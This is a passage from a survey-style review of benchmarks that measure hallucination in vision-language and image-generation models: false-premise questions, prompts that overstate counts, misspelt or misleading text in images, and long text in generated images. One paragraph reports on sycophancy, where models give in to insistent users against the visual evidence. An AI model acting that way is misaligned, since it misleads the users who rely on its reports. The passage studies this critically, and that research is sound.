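Khayatan and colleagues conclude that false premises are a stronger cause of hallucination than learned associations. This is true of most models, but InternVL3.5 lost 29 points between the random and the expected object and only 23 more when the question presupposed the object. A presupposing question about the *statue* would help separate the two causes, because it would show how much harm a false premise does when the object is implausible.

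The last two questions also differ in form. The first three come with the instruction "Please just answer yes or no", while the question about the logo is open and doesn't indicate that "there is no cap" is an acceptable reply. This difference may explain some of the final drop. Asking about the logo with four options, including "there is no cap", would be a useful check.

### Doubtful labels and a lenient judge

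Software identified the absent objects. An object detector searched for each object and marked it present if it matched a region with high confidence, or absent if it found no region. In uncertain cases, Qwen2-VL-7B classified the object using a close-up and a description of the whole picture. But Qwen2-VL-7B was also one of the models tested, and it scored highest on expected absent objects in both sets. The test may have favoured it because its outputs helped set the correct answers.

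Some labels also depend on fine distinctions. In one photograph, HalluScope counts a handbag as absent because the bag is a shopping bag. The baseball cap could be a similar case, since the first detector reported a cap and the later check reversed that result. Batters usually wear helmets, and if this one does, describing the logo on the helmet reflects a reasonable reading of the question.

The scoring of false premises may err in the other direction. GPT-5 mini judges whether an answer implies that the object is there, but it receives only the answer and the object's name, not the question. It is also instructed to mark the object as absent if the answer doesn't mention it. The one-word answer "Nike" would therefore probably count as rejecting the premise that there is a cap. Models that answer in full sentences, as LLaVA presumably did, don't benefit from this.

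### Training models to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues also trained two of the models to resist false premises. They used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. To create a pair, they usually asked the model the same question with and without a hint about which objects were present. A separate language model rated how much the answers in each pair differed, and training gave more weight to pairs that differed more.

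They tested the result on HalluScope and on CP-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 750 false-premise and 750 true-premise questions. The HalluScope figures here are averages over its two sets.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScope: resists false premises | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.0% → 82.8% |
| HalluScope: recognises present objects | 94.9% → 84.3% | 93.3% → 92.0% |
| CP-Bench: rejects false premises | 0.5% → 73.5% | 19.2% → 75.0% |
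| CP-Bench: accepts true premises | 100% → 72.4% | 88.0% → 69.6% |

The gains are large, but training also made both models reject too many true premises, more than a quarter of those on CP-Bench. The training still helped overall, since the average of the two CP-Bench scores rose from 50% to 73% for LLaVA and from 54% to 72% for Qwen2-VL. Measured on false premises alone, the improvement looks about three times as large.

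The choice of training pairs affects this trade-off. In a separate test, training LLaVA on 9,000 pairs with a clear contrast raised its HalluScope score on false premises to 81.1%, compared with 64.0% for 9,000 pairs with a moderate contrast. However, the model trained on clear contrasts recognised only 74.7% of present objects, compared with 88.4% for the model trained on moderate ones.

### Prompts that overstate a number

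HalluScope shows that a question can override what a model sees, but not how this happens inside the model. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates this using object counts. The researchers first asked three open models how many objects were in each picture. For the pictures a model counted correctly, they then asked it to describe one to five more objects than were there. For a picture of three waterlilies, the request might be "Describe the four waterlilies in the image."

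With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually corrected the wrong number in the prompt, but they accepted it in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they accepted the wrong number up to 80% or 90% of the time, almost regardless of its size, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models had counted the objects in all of these pictures correctly, so inability to count can't be the whole explanation. But they may have been uncertain about some of those counts. When asked directly, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects and a lower one for more. These initial probabilities were moderately correlated with how often the model accepted the wrong number for Qwen2-VL (0.37) and Janus-Pro (0.46), but barely for LLaVA-OneVision (0.10). This partly agrees with *MoGround*'s finding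 that irrelevant captions mostly change answers that were already uncertain.

### Switching off parts of the model

The researchers then looked for the components responsible, concentrating on attention heads, small parts of a model that pass information from one position in the input to another. To switch a head off, they replaced its output at each position with its average output across all positions, so it no longer carried information about particular words.

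They switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true one. They then switched off the ten highest-ranked heads together in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, and the top three in Qwen2-VL.

| Result | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the wrong number, all heads on | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
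| Repeats it, random heads off | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Repeats it, selected heads off | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true number, all heads on | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true number, selected heads off | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so general damage to those layers doesn't explain the improvement. The models still did ordinary counting about as well as before, and their scores on POPE and a broader test of visual skills changed by less than two points. This is direct evidence that a few heads carry the wrong number from the prompt into the answer.

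The heads seem to belong mainly to the language side of these systems. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision process images differently but use the same underlying language model, and they share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. Many are in the first layer, before the model has done much to combine text and image.

The researchers chose the heads for their effect on numbers, so a test on something else is more convincing. They used the same heads for colours, with prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" for a picture of a yellow one. Acceptance of the wrong colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of this drop is evasion, since 10% to 16% of the later answers named no colour and still counted as successes, but most of the improvement came from answers with the correct colour.

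The method is hard to use as a general remedy because the right number of heads to turn off differs between models, and a poor choice can remove most of the benefit. With three heads off, Qwen2-VL switched to the true number in 67% of the cases where it had been misled, but with ten off it did so in only 3%.

### When following the user is reasonable

A model that repeats a user's mistake may still have read the picture correctly. Sometimes it makes sense to trust the user, who may know that a fourth waterlily is just outside the frame, or may be using "cap" loosely for a helmet. In a writing exercise, "Describe the purple banana" is a reasonable request even if the banana in the picture is yellow. If the picture is blurred, the user's description may be the best evidence available.

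*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* addresses this objection in two ways. First, the counting prompts include the words "in the image", which makes it clear that the user wants a description of the picture. Second, the answers contain invented details, which wouldn't be necessary if the model were only repeating the user's number to be polite. For example, when Qwen2-VL saw two wineglasses and the prompt mentioned more, it described two glasses of red wine and then two empty ones that didn't exist. The colour prompts, however, leave out "in the image", so some of those answers may have been reasonable responses to an imaginative request.

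Automatic scoring can blur the same distinction. In the counting test, a program takes the first number in the answer that isn't part of a denial, so "The four waterlilies are white" counts as a hallucination just as a detailed description of the fourth flower does. Only the description clearly shows that the model made something up.

A well-designed item rules out other explanations for a wrong answer, such as mistaking a helmet for a cap or assuming that the cap is out of view. For the baseball cap, the designer could choose a photograph in which the batter's whole head is visible and bare, and ask, "In this image, what logo is on the batter's cap?" A matching photograph with a cap would catch models that reject every premise. The designer could also repeat the question with the sentence "If the question doesn't fit the image, say so." If the errors disappear, the model could detect that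 there was no cap but followed the question's premise, and better instructions may be enough to fix the problem.

Deference is harder to justify under user pressure, when the model has answered correctly and the user insists that it is wrong without giving new evidence ("Look again, he's definitely wearing a cap"). *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* cites work from 2025 by Deng and colleagues, who found that models tend to favour text when it conflicts with an image, and by Pi and colleagues, who studied how this can turn into sycophancy, or agreeing with users against the evidence. HalluScope, PhD and MMDT's misleading questions don't include such follow-ups, so a model that does well on them might still give in when a user objects. The models in HalluScope and the counting study also have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide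 to how the largest models of 2026 respond to a false premise or an insistent user.

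## Reading text in images

Text in an image, such as a misspelt sign or a caption that is wrong about the scene, is a clear test of hallucination because the correct answer is exact. Two people might call the same motorcycle black and dark grey, but a sign that reads "diffcult" has only one correct transcription. A model's knowledge of language also biases it towards "difficult", which is far more common. An answer of "difficult" suggests that the model corrected the word, while "dilfcult" suggests that it misread a letter.

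### Four text traps in MMDT

MMDT's OCR scenario for image-to-text models has four sub-scenarios. The invoice and shop examples here are illustrations.

| Trap | Example | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt word | "What is written in the image?" for a picture of the word "diffcult" | "diffcult" |
| Contradicting background | The same question for the word "rainy" over a sunny scene | "rainy" |
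| Misleading question about a document | "Who signed the invoice on 5 May?" when the date on it is 3 May | A negative word such as "no" or "not" |
| Misleading question about a scene | "Why is the shop closed?" when the sign in the window reads "open" | A negative word |

Xu and colleagues made the misspellings by adding, removing or changing one letter of a common word. For the misleading questions, they had Llama 3 rewrite questions from DocVQA, which covers scanned documents, and TextVQA, which covers photographs containing text. They kept 500 of 1,200 candidates, apparently 125 of each kind.

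| Model | Misspelt word | Contradicting background | Misleading, document | Misleading, scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 33.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 70.4% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 21.6% | 61.6% | 32.8% | 27.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4V | 11.2% | 43.2% | 32.8% | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Nova Pro | 13.6% | 44.8% | 16.8% | 29.6% | 26.2% |
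| Nova Lite | 12.0% | 43.2% | 15.2% | 31.2% | 25.4% |
| Four other models | 3.2–14.4% | 15.2–49.6% | 5.6–21.6% | 4.0–21.6% | 11.0–19.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 is the best at OCR, but GPT-4o was better at reading the text in images. Llama 3.2 has the highest average only because it rejected far more false claims about documents. GPT-4o scored highest on misspellings and contradicting backgrounds but came eighth of ten on misleading questions about scenes, which mostly test whether a model objects to a false premise, not whether it can copy letters. For choosing a model to transcribe handwritten forms, the misspelling scores are more useful than the average.

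Models with the same average can also have opposite weaknesses. GPT-4V and Nova Pro both average 26.2%, but GPT-4V did better on documents and Nova Pro did better on scenes.

Nova Lite scored 80.4% on MMDT's other misleading questions but passed only 15.2% of the document questions. The higher score is unlikely to come from a habit of objecting to everything, because that habit should have let it pass nearly all the document questions too.

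The misspelling scores understate how well the models read misspelled words. The three surrogate models read 24% to 36% of the full pool correctly but failed every misspelling in the selected set. GPT-4o scored 39.2% on that selected set, so it would probably have done better on the full pool.

MMDT also lacks a control for legibility. A model may fail on "diffcult" because the lettering is hard to read, which could be tested with a picture of "difficult" in the same lettering. For "rainy", the control would be the same word on a plain background. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V tends to give related words instead of the written one, but they don't count how many wrong answers were the correct spelling of a misspelled word.

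The matching rule can also count a corrected misspelling as a faithful reading. If a misspelling drops the last letter of a word, as in "telephon", a program that searches for those letters anywhere in the answer would find them in the corrected "telephone". Matching whole words would prevent this.

### Transcribing or correcting

A larger test with better controls comes from researchers at Amazon. Lee, Mohta and colleagues, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, took the text files of 1,706 documents from arXiv and GitHub, altered some of the words, and turned the result into page images. The altered file then served as the answer key, so nobody had to label the pages by hand. Each document has an unaltered version and three altered ones:

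| Version | What happens to "standard" |
|---|---|
| Random | Random letters replace every letter: "xkpmewqi" |
| Scrambled | The inner letters change places: "sdanartd" |
| Look-alike | Similar-looking letters replace some of the originals: "stsnbard" |

The researchers changed only words of four or more letters and left out very common words. They asked each model to convert the page to Markdown, a simple text format, and scored the result in two ways. Edit similarity counts how many single-character changes would turn the output into the answer key, relative to its length. F1 works on whole words and combines precision, the share of the model's words that are right, with recall, the share of the correct words that it produced:

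F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The choice between edit similarity and F1 matters a great deal here. If a model reads "diffcult" as "difficult", edit similarity is still 0.89, since the error is one edit in nine characters, but the word counts as wrong for F1. With look-alike letters, the larger Qwen3-VL model lost 3.1 points on edit similarity and 12.4 on F1. A lenient measure, such as one that allows one wrong letter per word, can hide the error that the test is meant to find, though ignoring capital letters or punctuation would be harmless.

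These are the F1 results for the arXiv documents. The last column shows how often a model wrote the original word when it got a look-alike word wrong.

| Model | F1, unaltered | Random | Scrambled | Look-alike | Look-alike errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B (general) | 92.6 | −1.9 | −6.5 | −12.4 | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 90.7 | −9.9 | −11.4 | −14.2 | 64% |
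| DeepSeek-OCR 2 (OCR-trained) | 90.0 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 | 38% |
| MinerU 2.5 (OCR-trained) | 89.7 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −7.6 | 50% |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 (OCR-trained) | 89.7 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −2.9 | 63% |
| GLM-OCR (OCR-trained) | 91.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 66% |
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 89.0 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 15% |

A 12-point drop is large because Lee and colleagues altered only about 12% of the words in an average arXiv document. If every word counts equally, a model that got all of the altered words wrong would lose roughly 12 points. By that measure, Qwen3-VL-235B got nearly all of the look-alike words wrong, about half of the scrambled ones and about a sixth of the random strings. These estimates are rough because the F1 score may treat repeated words differently.

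The random strings serve as a control. Qwen3-VL-235B could copy most of them, so it can read individual letters, yet it usually turned "stsnbard" back into "standard". Difficulty recognising letters can't easily explain that. Look-alike letters are harder to tell apart, but they were still legible, because Tesseract, a traditional program that recognises text without a large language model, scored almost as well on the same pages. Qwen3-VL-4B is a less clear case because it also lost 9.9 points on random strings, which suggests that it has trouble reading unfamiliar text of any kind.

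Models almost never restored the original word when a random string had replaced it. They could in principle have guessed some of these words from the rest of the sentence, so context doesn't seem to trigger the correction unless the written word also resembles the original.

Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting is a fundamental characteristic of vision-language models, whether or not developers have trained them for OCR. But training for OCR can evidently make rewriting rare. On the rough estimate above, GLM-OCR got about 13% of the look-alike words wrong and DeepSeek-OCR 2 about 69%. GLM-OCR restored the original in 66% of its errors and DeepSeek-OCR 2 in 38%, so GLM-OCR restored roughly 9% of all look-alike words and DeepSeek-OCR 2 about 26%. The last column of the table makes GLM-OCR look worse, and seems to support the paper's conclusion, because it leaves out how often each model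 made errors.

The researchers drew a mistaken conclusion about Tesseract from the same column. They write that it always transcribed scrambled and random words correctly, because none of its errors on the arXiv versions restored the original. But those figures cover only its errors, so they show that Tesseract doesn't correct words when it fails but don't measure how often it fails.

### Whether the prompt asks for a literal copy

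Someone converting an old report to Markdown might be glad to see "prbolem" corrected to "problem", but a lawyer or historian may need the original spelling. Lee and colleagues told the models not to add any text "other than what is written in the document", which a model could reasonably take to allow correcting obvious typos. They deliberately left out explicit instructions about typos to see what models do by default.

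Their results therefore show what the models do by default, and testing whether they can do otherwise would require a second prompt. The designer could run the same pages with the instruction "Copy every word letter by letter, including any spelling mistakes." Any remaining corrections would contradict both the page and the instruction, which is a much clearer case of hallucination. The same comparison would be useful for MMDT's question, "What is written in the image?"

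### Text without an ordinary meaning

Unlike artificial misspellings, serial numbers and half-hidden signs are common in the real world, and no language model could predict what they say. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, introduce TextHalu-Bench, which has 1,730 items built around such text. They chose pictures from seven public datasets that contain isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words in settings such as shops, factories and roads. Some questions test whether the model can read the text ("spotting"), and others test whether it can use what it has read ("understanding").

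TextHalu-Bench grew out of a simpler experiment, in which the researchers edited "MOTEL" on a sign to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". Models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". Pairs like these are better controlled than most of the benchmark, because only one letter on the sign changes. The benchmark also favours text that is hard to see, including low-contrast lettering and unusual fonts. A model that misreads a faint serial number may just have poor vision, so a low score alone doesn't show that learned language overrode the image.

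To find out where the error arises, Liu and colleagues looked inside the models. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can turn the state at each layer into a prediction of the next piece of text. They located the first piece at which an answer departed from the correct one and calculated a score for every layer:

hallucination tendency = P(wrong piece) ÷ (P(wrong piece) + P(correct piece))

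Suppose one layer gives the wrong piece a probability of 0.30 and the correct piece 0.10. The score is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, so this layer favours the error. If another layer gives them 0.05 and 0.15, the score is 0.25, so that layer favours the correct piece. Some middle layers favoured the correct text even though the final answer was wrong.

The researchers then measured how much of the attention among the parts of the image went to the area containing the text. Layers with more attention on the text were less prone to hallucinate in two models on three existing benchmarks.

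Liu and colleagues suggest that accurate attention causes the lower tendency to hallucinate, but a correlation across layers is weak evidence for that because layers at different depths have different functions. The middle layers might both gather information from the text in the image and come before the stage where learned language has its strongest effect. In that case, attention would matter less than depth. A direct test would be to force a layer to attend to the text and check whether the answer changes.

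Their proposed remedy comes closer to a causal test. It estimates where the text is, finds the layer with the most attention on that area, and blends this layer's state into the final one before the model answers:

new final state = (1 − w) × final state + w × state of the chosen layer

Here w sets how much the chosen layer contributes. The method needs no training and improved existing models by about 4% on TextHalu-Bench. This suggests that the chosen layer contains useful information about the letters that is lost later. It doesn't establish that attention put the information there, because the method changes the state without changing the attention.

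### Admitting that text is unreadable

If a coffee stain covers the dose on a prescription, a model should report the text it can read and say that the dose is unreadable. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) presents KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that tests this with identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. Its designers simulated damage such as blur, low contrast and covered areas, and marked, pixel by pixel, which text was still reliable.

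Damaged documents are a fair test as long as people agree on which parts are unreadable. MMDT's definition of hallucination excludes unclear inputs, but it need not exclude these documents, because a person can see that a stain hides a number and the correct response is therefore clear. Slight blur is harder to judge, since one reader may make out a digit that another can't.

Scoring has to give models a reason to abstain. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p gains p − c × (1 − p) on average by guessing, so a guess pays only if

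p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With no penalty for errors, a model scores best by always guessing, even when the image is a completely black rectangle. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of four points, only if it is more than 80% sure. A high penalty makes sense for a prescription, where a wrong dose is far worse than a request for a better scan. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for errors, so it rewards the confident guesses that a hallucination test should discourage.

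The score also needs to include readable fields, or a model could succeed by refusing everything. The KIE-HVQA paper describes a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to recognise visual uncertainty and to refuse when appropriate. It scored about 28 points higher than GPT-4o on the paper's measure of hallucination-free accuracy, with no significant loss on standard tasks. The comparison favours the smaller model because it was trained in the behaviour the benchmark rewards, but it does show that a small model can learn to abstain without becoming much worse at reading.

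### Text that is wrong about the scene

Text in an image can mislead a model about the rest of the picture, even when the model reads every word correctly. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this with VisualTextTrap, a set of 6,057 multiple-choice items about videos. In one video, a person in a grey jacket ties a horse to a pole and then opens a black case. The text over the video states that the person "cleans the stable", which is one of the wrong options.

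The videos and questions come from three existing collections, LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false text. Qi and colleagues put it on every frame, in varying colours and positions, without covering anything needed for the answer. Items come in three conditions:

- **No added text** shows whether the model can answer from the video.
- **False text** contradicts the video.
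- **True text** agrees with the video, and catches a model that has learned to reject whatever the text claims.

The true-text condition is particularly useful because captions and labels are usually right, and a model that ignored them all would be less helpful. But only 389 groups of items include all three conditions. These groups give the cleanest comparisons, since differences in the other groups may partly reflect different videos.

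Qi and colleagues also rated how strongly each piece of false text contradicts the video:

| Level | Kind of contradiction |
|---|---|
| 1 | A peripheral detail that doesn't rule out the correct answer |
| 2 | An action or state attributed to the wrong person or object |
| 3 | A wrong property, such as colour or posture, of the right object |
| 4 | An incompatible description, such as "on the floor" for something on a table |
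| 5 | The exact opposite, such as "left" for "right" |

The scale mixes the strength of a contradiction with its relevance to the question. Level 1 text may give a model no reason to choose any particular wrong option, while level 5 text usually suggests a specific one. If errors increase along the scale, the cause may be that the text is more relevant to the question. Rating relevance separately would solve this.

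The results below are for false text only. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, followed by the share of its errors that matched the false text.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% / 33.5% | 60.1% / 28.7% | 61.9% / 45.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% / 76.7% | 42.6% / 60.4% | 26.7% / 82.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% / 80.4% | 34.7% / 63.8% | 15.7% / 82.3% |
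| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% / 79.6% | 28.4% / 65.6% | 12.1% / 83.2% |
| VTHM-MoE (trained to resist false text) | 77.1% / 35.8% | 42.6% / 50.2% | 52.7% / 49.3% |

Each question has three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would match the false text in about a third of its errors. The Qwen models' errors matched it 60% to 83% of the time, which is strong evidence that the text misled them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors matched it at close to the chance rate on LLaVA-Video and VideoMME, so most of its mistakes there were probably ordinary failures to understand the video. The text clearly misled it only on TemporalBench, where questions depend on fine details of timing and movement.

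Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than the models in MMDT, and these results suggest that the best commercial models have become fairly hard to mislead with false captions. The results are only weak evidence about whether those models would copy "diffcult" as written, because transcribing a caption is a different skill from resisting one.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that false text lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on VideoMME by 15.3 points in one place and by only 0.7 in another. The smaller drop fits Gemini's errors better. If the text had moved 15 points' worth of correct answers to the false option, that option would account for more than half of Gemini's errors, but the reported share is 28.7%. The paper also reports that Qwen3-VL-235B answered 50.2% of the false-text items on LLaVA-Video correctly and repeated the false text on 60.1%. No answer can do both, so the two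 shares can't total more than 100%, and at least one must be wrong. The large gap between Gemini and the Qwen models appears on all three collections and is probably real, but small differences in the table are not very reliable.

As the contradictions went from weak to strong, the share of Gemini's errors that matched the text fell by 10% to 32% in relative terms, depending on the collection, while the share for Qwen3-VL-235B rose by 1% to 41%. A capable model may notice a blatant contradiction more easily, while a weaker model may be led more clearly to the wrong option.

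VTHM-MoE, the researchers' own attempt at a solution, processes each video twice, once for the text and once for the scene, and uses the difference between the two results as a warning sign. It beat Gemini by about 4 points on LLaVA-Video but trailed it by 17.5 on VideoMME and 9 on TemporalBench. Its training videos also came from LLaVA-Video, so some of its success there may not carry over to other videos.

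### False text that favours one answer

False text can do harm by adding confusion or by pointing to a particular wrong answer. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by changing the text while keeping the image, question and options the same. The model receives the text alongside the image, as it does when software passes it a caption or recognised text, so it doesn't have to read the text from the picture.

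Suppose the picture shows a black motorcycle, and the question is what colour it is: black, red, blue or white. The five kinds of text might then look like this:

| Kind of text | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "Its paintwork is the colour of coal." |
| Off-question | "It is parked beside a kerb." |
| Contradictory | "Its paintwork is the colour of grass." |
| Option-redirecting | "Its paintwork is the colour of a fire engine." |
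| Irrelevant | A passage from Wikipedia about a river |

Grass and a fire engine are both wrong, but only the fire engine suggests one of the available answers, red. Comparing them therefore shows how much more harm text does when it supports an available answer. Le and colleagues didn't let the redirecting text name its option, which rules out simple word matching. They also matched its length to that of the faithful text for the same question, and people checked every item.

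The study tested six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Text that supported a wrong option caused the largest losses for every model and dataset, with accuracy falling by up to 53.1%. False text that didn't support any option usually did much less harm. Larger models weren't reliably safer. On two of the datasets, Qwen2.5-VL lost more accuracy with 7 billion parameters than with 3 billion.

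In multiple-choice tests such as VisualTextTrap, the false text often supports one of the wrong options, so these tests measure something close to the worst case. The same models would probably look more robust if the captions were wrong in ways unrelated to the answer options. Open questions avoid this problem because there are no listed options for the text to support, but they are harder to score.

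Le and colleagues also tried shifting the models' internal states towards the visual evidence as the models answered. This raised accuracy with redirecting text by an average of 7.0 points but lowered it by 1.3 points with faithful text.

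## Drawing text in generated images

Drawing a word should be one of the easier tasks for a text-to-image model, because the prompt spells the word out and the model only has to copy it. MMDT's OCR scenario tests whether the rest of the prompt can interfere with the copying. Its scores date from early 2025, when most models often got single words wrong. The best models can now draw whole pages of text, so most of this scenario needs replacing.

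### Four ways to disturb a word

Xu and colleagues took common English words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and put each into the prompt "Generate an image of the text 'xxx'." The words were supposed to have fewer than eight letters, but one of their examples, "telephone", has nine. They made the prompts harder in four ways and kept the 500 of 1,000 candidates on which the surrogate models did worst, apparently 125 of each kind.

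Here is the word "stop" with all four difficulties. The green light and the distortion follow MMDT's examples, and the rest is an illustration.

| Difficulty | What the prompt adds | A likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting scene | A green traffic light stands beside the word | The word "go" |
| Described distortion | The letters stretch vertically and bend to the right | Letters that nobody can read |
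| Busy background | The word hangs over a street full of cars, trees and people | No word at all |
| Similar word | A passage explains what a shop is | The word "shop" |

MMDT's own example of the last kind explains "quiet" in a prompt that asks for "quite".

An OCR program reads each picture, and the picture passes if the detected text includes the target word. The program doesn't check the rest of the prompt, so a model could turn the green light red, draw "stop" in plain straight letters, or write both "stop" and "shop", and still pass. Blurring is one of the distortions that Xu and colleagues use, but a model that blurs the word as requested may fail because the program can't read it. On those prompts, a model could score better by ignoring the request to blur.

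### What Flux's lead shows

| Model | Average | Similar word | Contradicting scene | Busy background | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 60.4% | 76.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| Nova Canvas | 34.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% | 28.8% | 32.8% |
| Openjourney | 29.6% | 24.8% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 45.6% |
| Dreamlike | 26.0% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| DALL·E 3 | 21.2% | 29.6% | 22.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
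| SDXL | 20.2% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 2 | 11.2–12.4% | 10.4–17.6% | 8.8–20.8% | 5.6–12.8% | 5.6–12.8% |

Xu and colleagues write that Flux is more than 30% ahead of the other models and that none of the others reached 30%. Nova Canvas's results contradict both statements. Both would be correct without that model, so the researchers may have added it later without updating the text.

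MMDT also concludes that Flux can draw accurate text *even with* distracting descriptions. But it doesn't report how the models do on the plain prompt, so its scores mix the ability to spell with resistance to distraction. The same scores could arise in different ways. If Flux could draw 65% of these words correctly from a plain prompt and DALL·E 3 could draw 25%, the added descriptions would lower their scores by about 5 and 4 points, and nearly all of Flux's lead would come from spelling. If both models could draw 80% of the words from a plain prompt, the descriptions would lower Flux's score by 20 points and DALL·E 3's by 59.

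The first explanation seems closer to the truth. DALL·E 3 came first in four of MMDT's other five scenarios, so it seems unlikely to be unusually easy to distract here. Human raters in *IMAGINE-E* (2025) also scored FLUX.1 above DALL·E 3 on general text writing, 8.33 to 6.67. That supports a difference in spelling, but it can't show how much of the 39-point gap spelling explains.

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) deals with the same problem by testing plain copying first. Models have to reproduce Wikipedia passages of 64 to 512 words on a white page, and only those that produce clear text go on to the reasoning tests.

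### From single words to full pages

In *STRICT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can draw before it breaks down. They asked ten models for a typed page containing a passage of 5 to 5,000 characters in English, French or Chinese, though only the strongest models got the longest passages. They then compared the text in the picture with the original, using an edit distance from 0 (identical texts) to 1.

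GPT-4o scored 0.03 on English passages of 300 characters, 0.10 at 800, 0.30 at 2,000 and 0.65 at 5,000. FLUX 1.1 pro, from the same family as MMDT's winner, already scored 0.77 at 50 characters, so success on single words is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model draws sentences.

When asked for a typed page, some models produced almost no text and drew the subject of the passage instead, which is a clear hallucination. One example used a passage beginning "Asia is the largest continent".

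These scores quickly went out of date, as later benchmarks show. *X-Omni* (2025) introduced LongText-Bench, whose English texts mostly have 10 to 50 words. By October 2026, according to *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), published scores for strong models were all between 96% and 99%, and the test was nearly saturated.

*UltraText Bench* (2026) is much harder. Its 432 prompts describe scenes such as shop signs, receipts and web pages, each with 4 to 12 pieces of text. The English prompts average 490 characters at the easiest level and 2,387 at the hardest, while the Chinese prompts average 395 and 744. A vision-language model rates each picture from 0 to 100. The LongText-Bench scores below come from *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), and the arrows show the change from UltraText's easiest level to its hardest.

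| Model | LongText, English | LongText, Chinese | UltraText, English | UltraText, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99.7 → 99.4 | 99.3 → 98.6 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 97.9% | 97.8% | 81.0 → 29.5 | 55.3 → 28.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 94.3% | 94.6% | 73.8 → 17.6 | 64.4 → 16.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 91.7% | 92.6% | 79.7 → 25.1 | 73.7 → 38.0 |
| GPT Image 1 | 95.6% | 61.9% | 75.8 → 37.9 | 30.5 → 9.1 |

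HiDream-O1-Image scores slightly higher than GPT Image 2 on LongText-Bench but 54 points lower overall on UltraText. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, their ranking may reflect little more than noise and small differences in how the scoring treats each model's images.

UltraText's scores are ratings, so a 99 doesn't mean that 99% of the characters are right. Letter clarity makes up 30% of the overall score, so clear letters earn points even when the text is nonsense. FLUX.1 [Dev] received 18.2 overall even though its rating for correct and complete text was only 0.9.

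*MOSS-Image Technical Report* introduces LongLongTextBench, a test of 240 literary passages averaging 1,340 characters. The score is the share of the requested text that appears in the picture, averaged over six groups of passages sorted by language and length. GPT Image 2 scored 99.0% and Nano Banana Pro 96.6%, but FLUX.2 scored only 11.8%.

Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 92.8% on the shortest English passages but only 13.3% on the longest Chinese ones. It scored 90.8 on UltraText's hardest Chinese prompts, which split a shorter text into about eight pieces. The two scoring methods differ, but the gap between the Chinese results is large enough to suggest that filling a page with one passage and filling a scene with many labels are separate skills.

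### Several pieces of text and other scripts

Splitting text into pieces used to make it noticeably harder to draw. *Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (2025) introduced CVTG-2K, a benchmark in which models must draw two to five pieces of text in one picture, with about 39 characters in total. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, reports that leading models got 83% to 87% of the words right and that every system did worse with more pieces.

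Adding more pieces of text to an image no longer lowers every model's score. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports that GPT Image 1 fell from 87.8% with two pieces to 82.2% with five, while GPT Image 2 rose from 89.0% to 90.4%.

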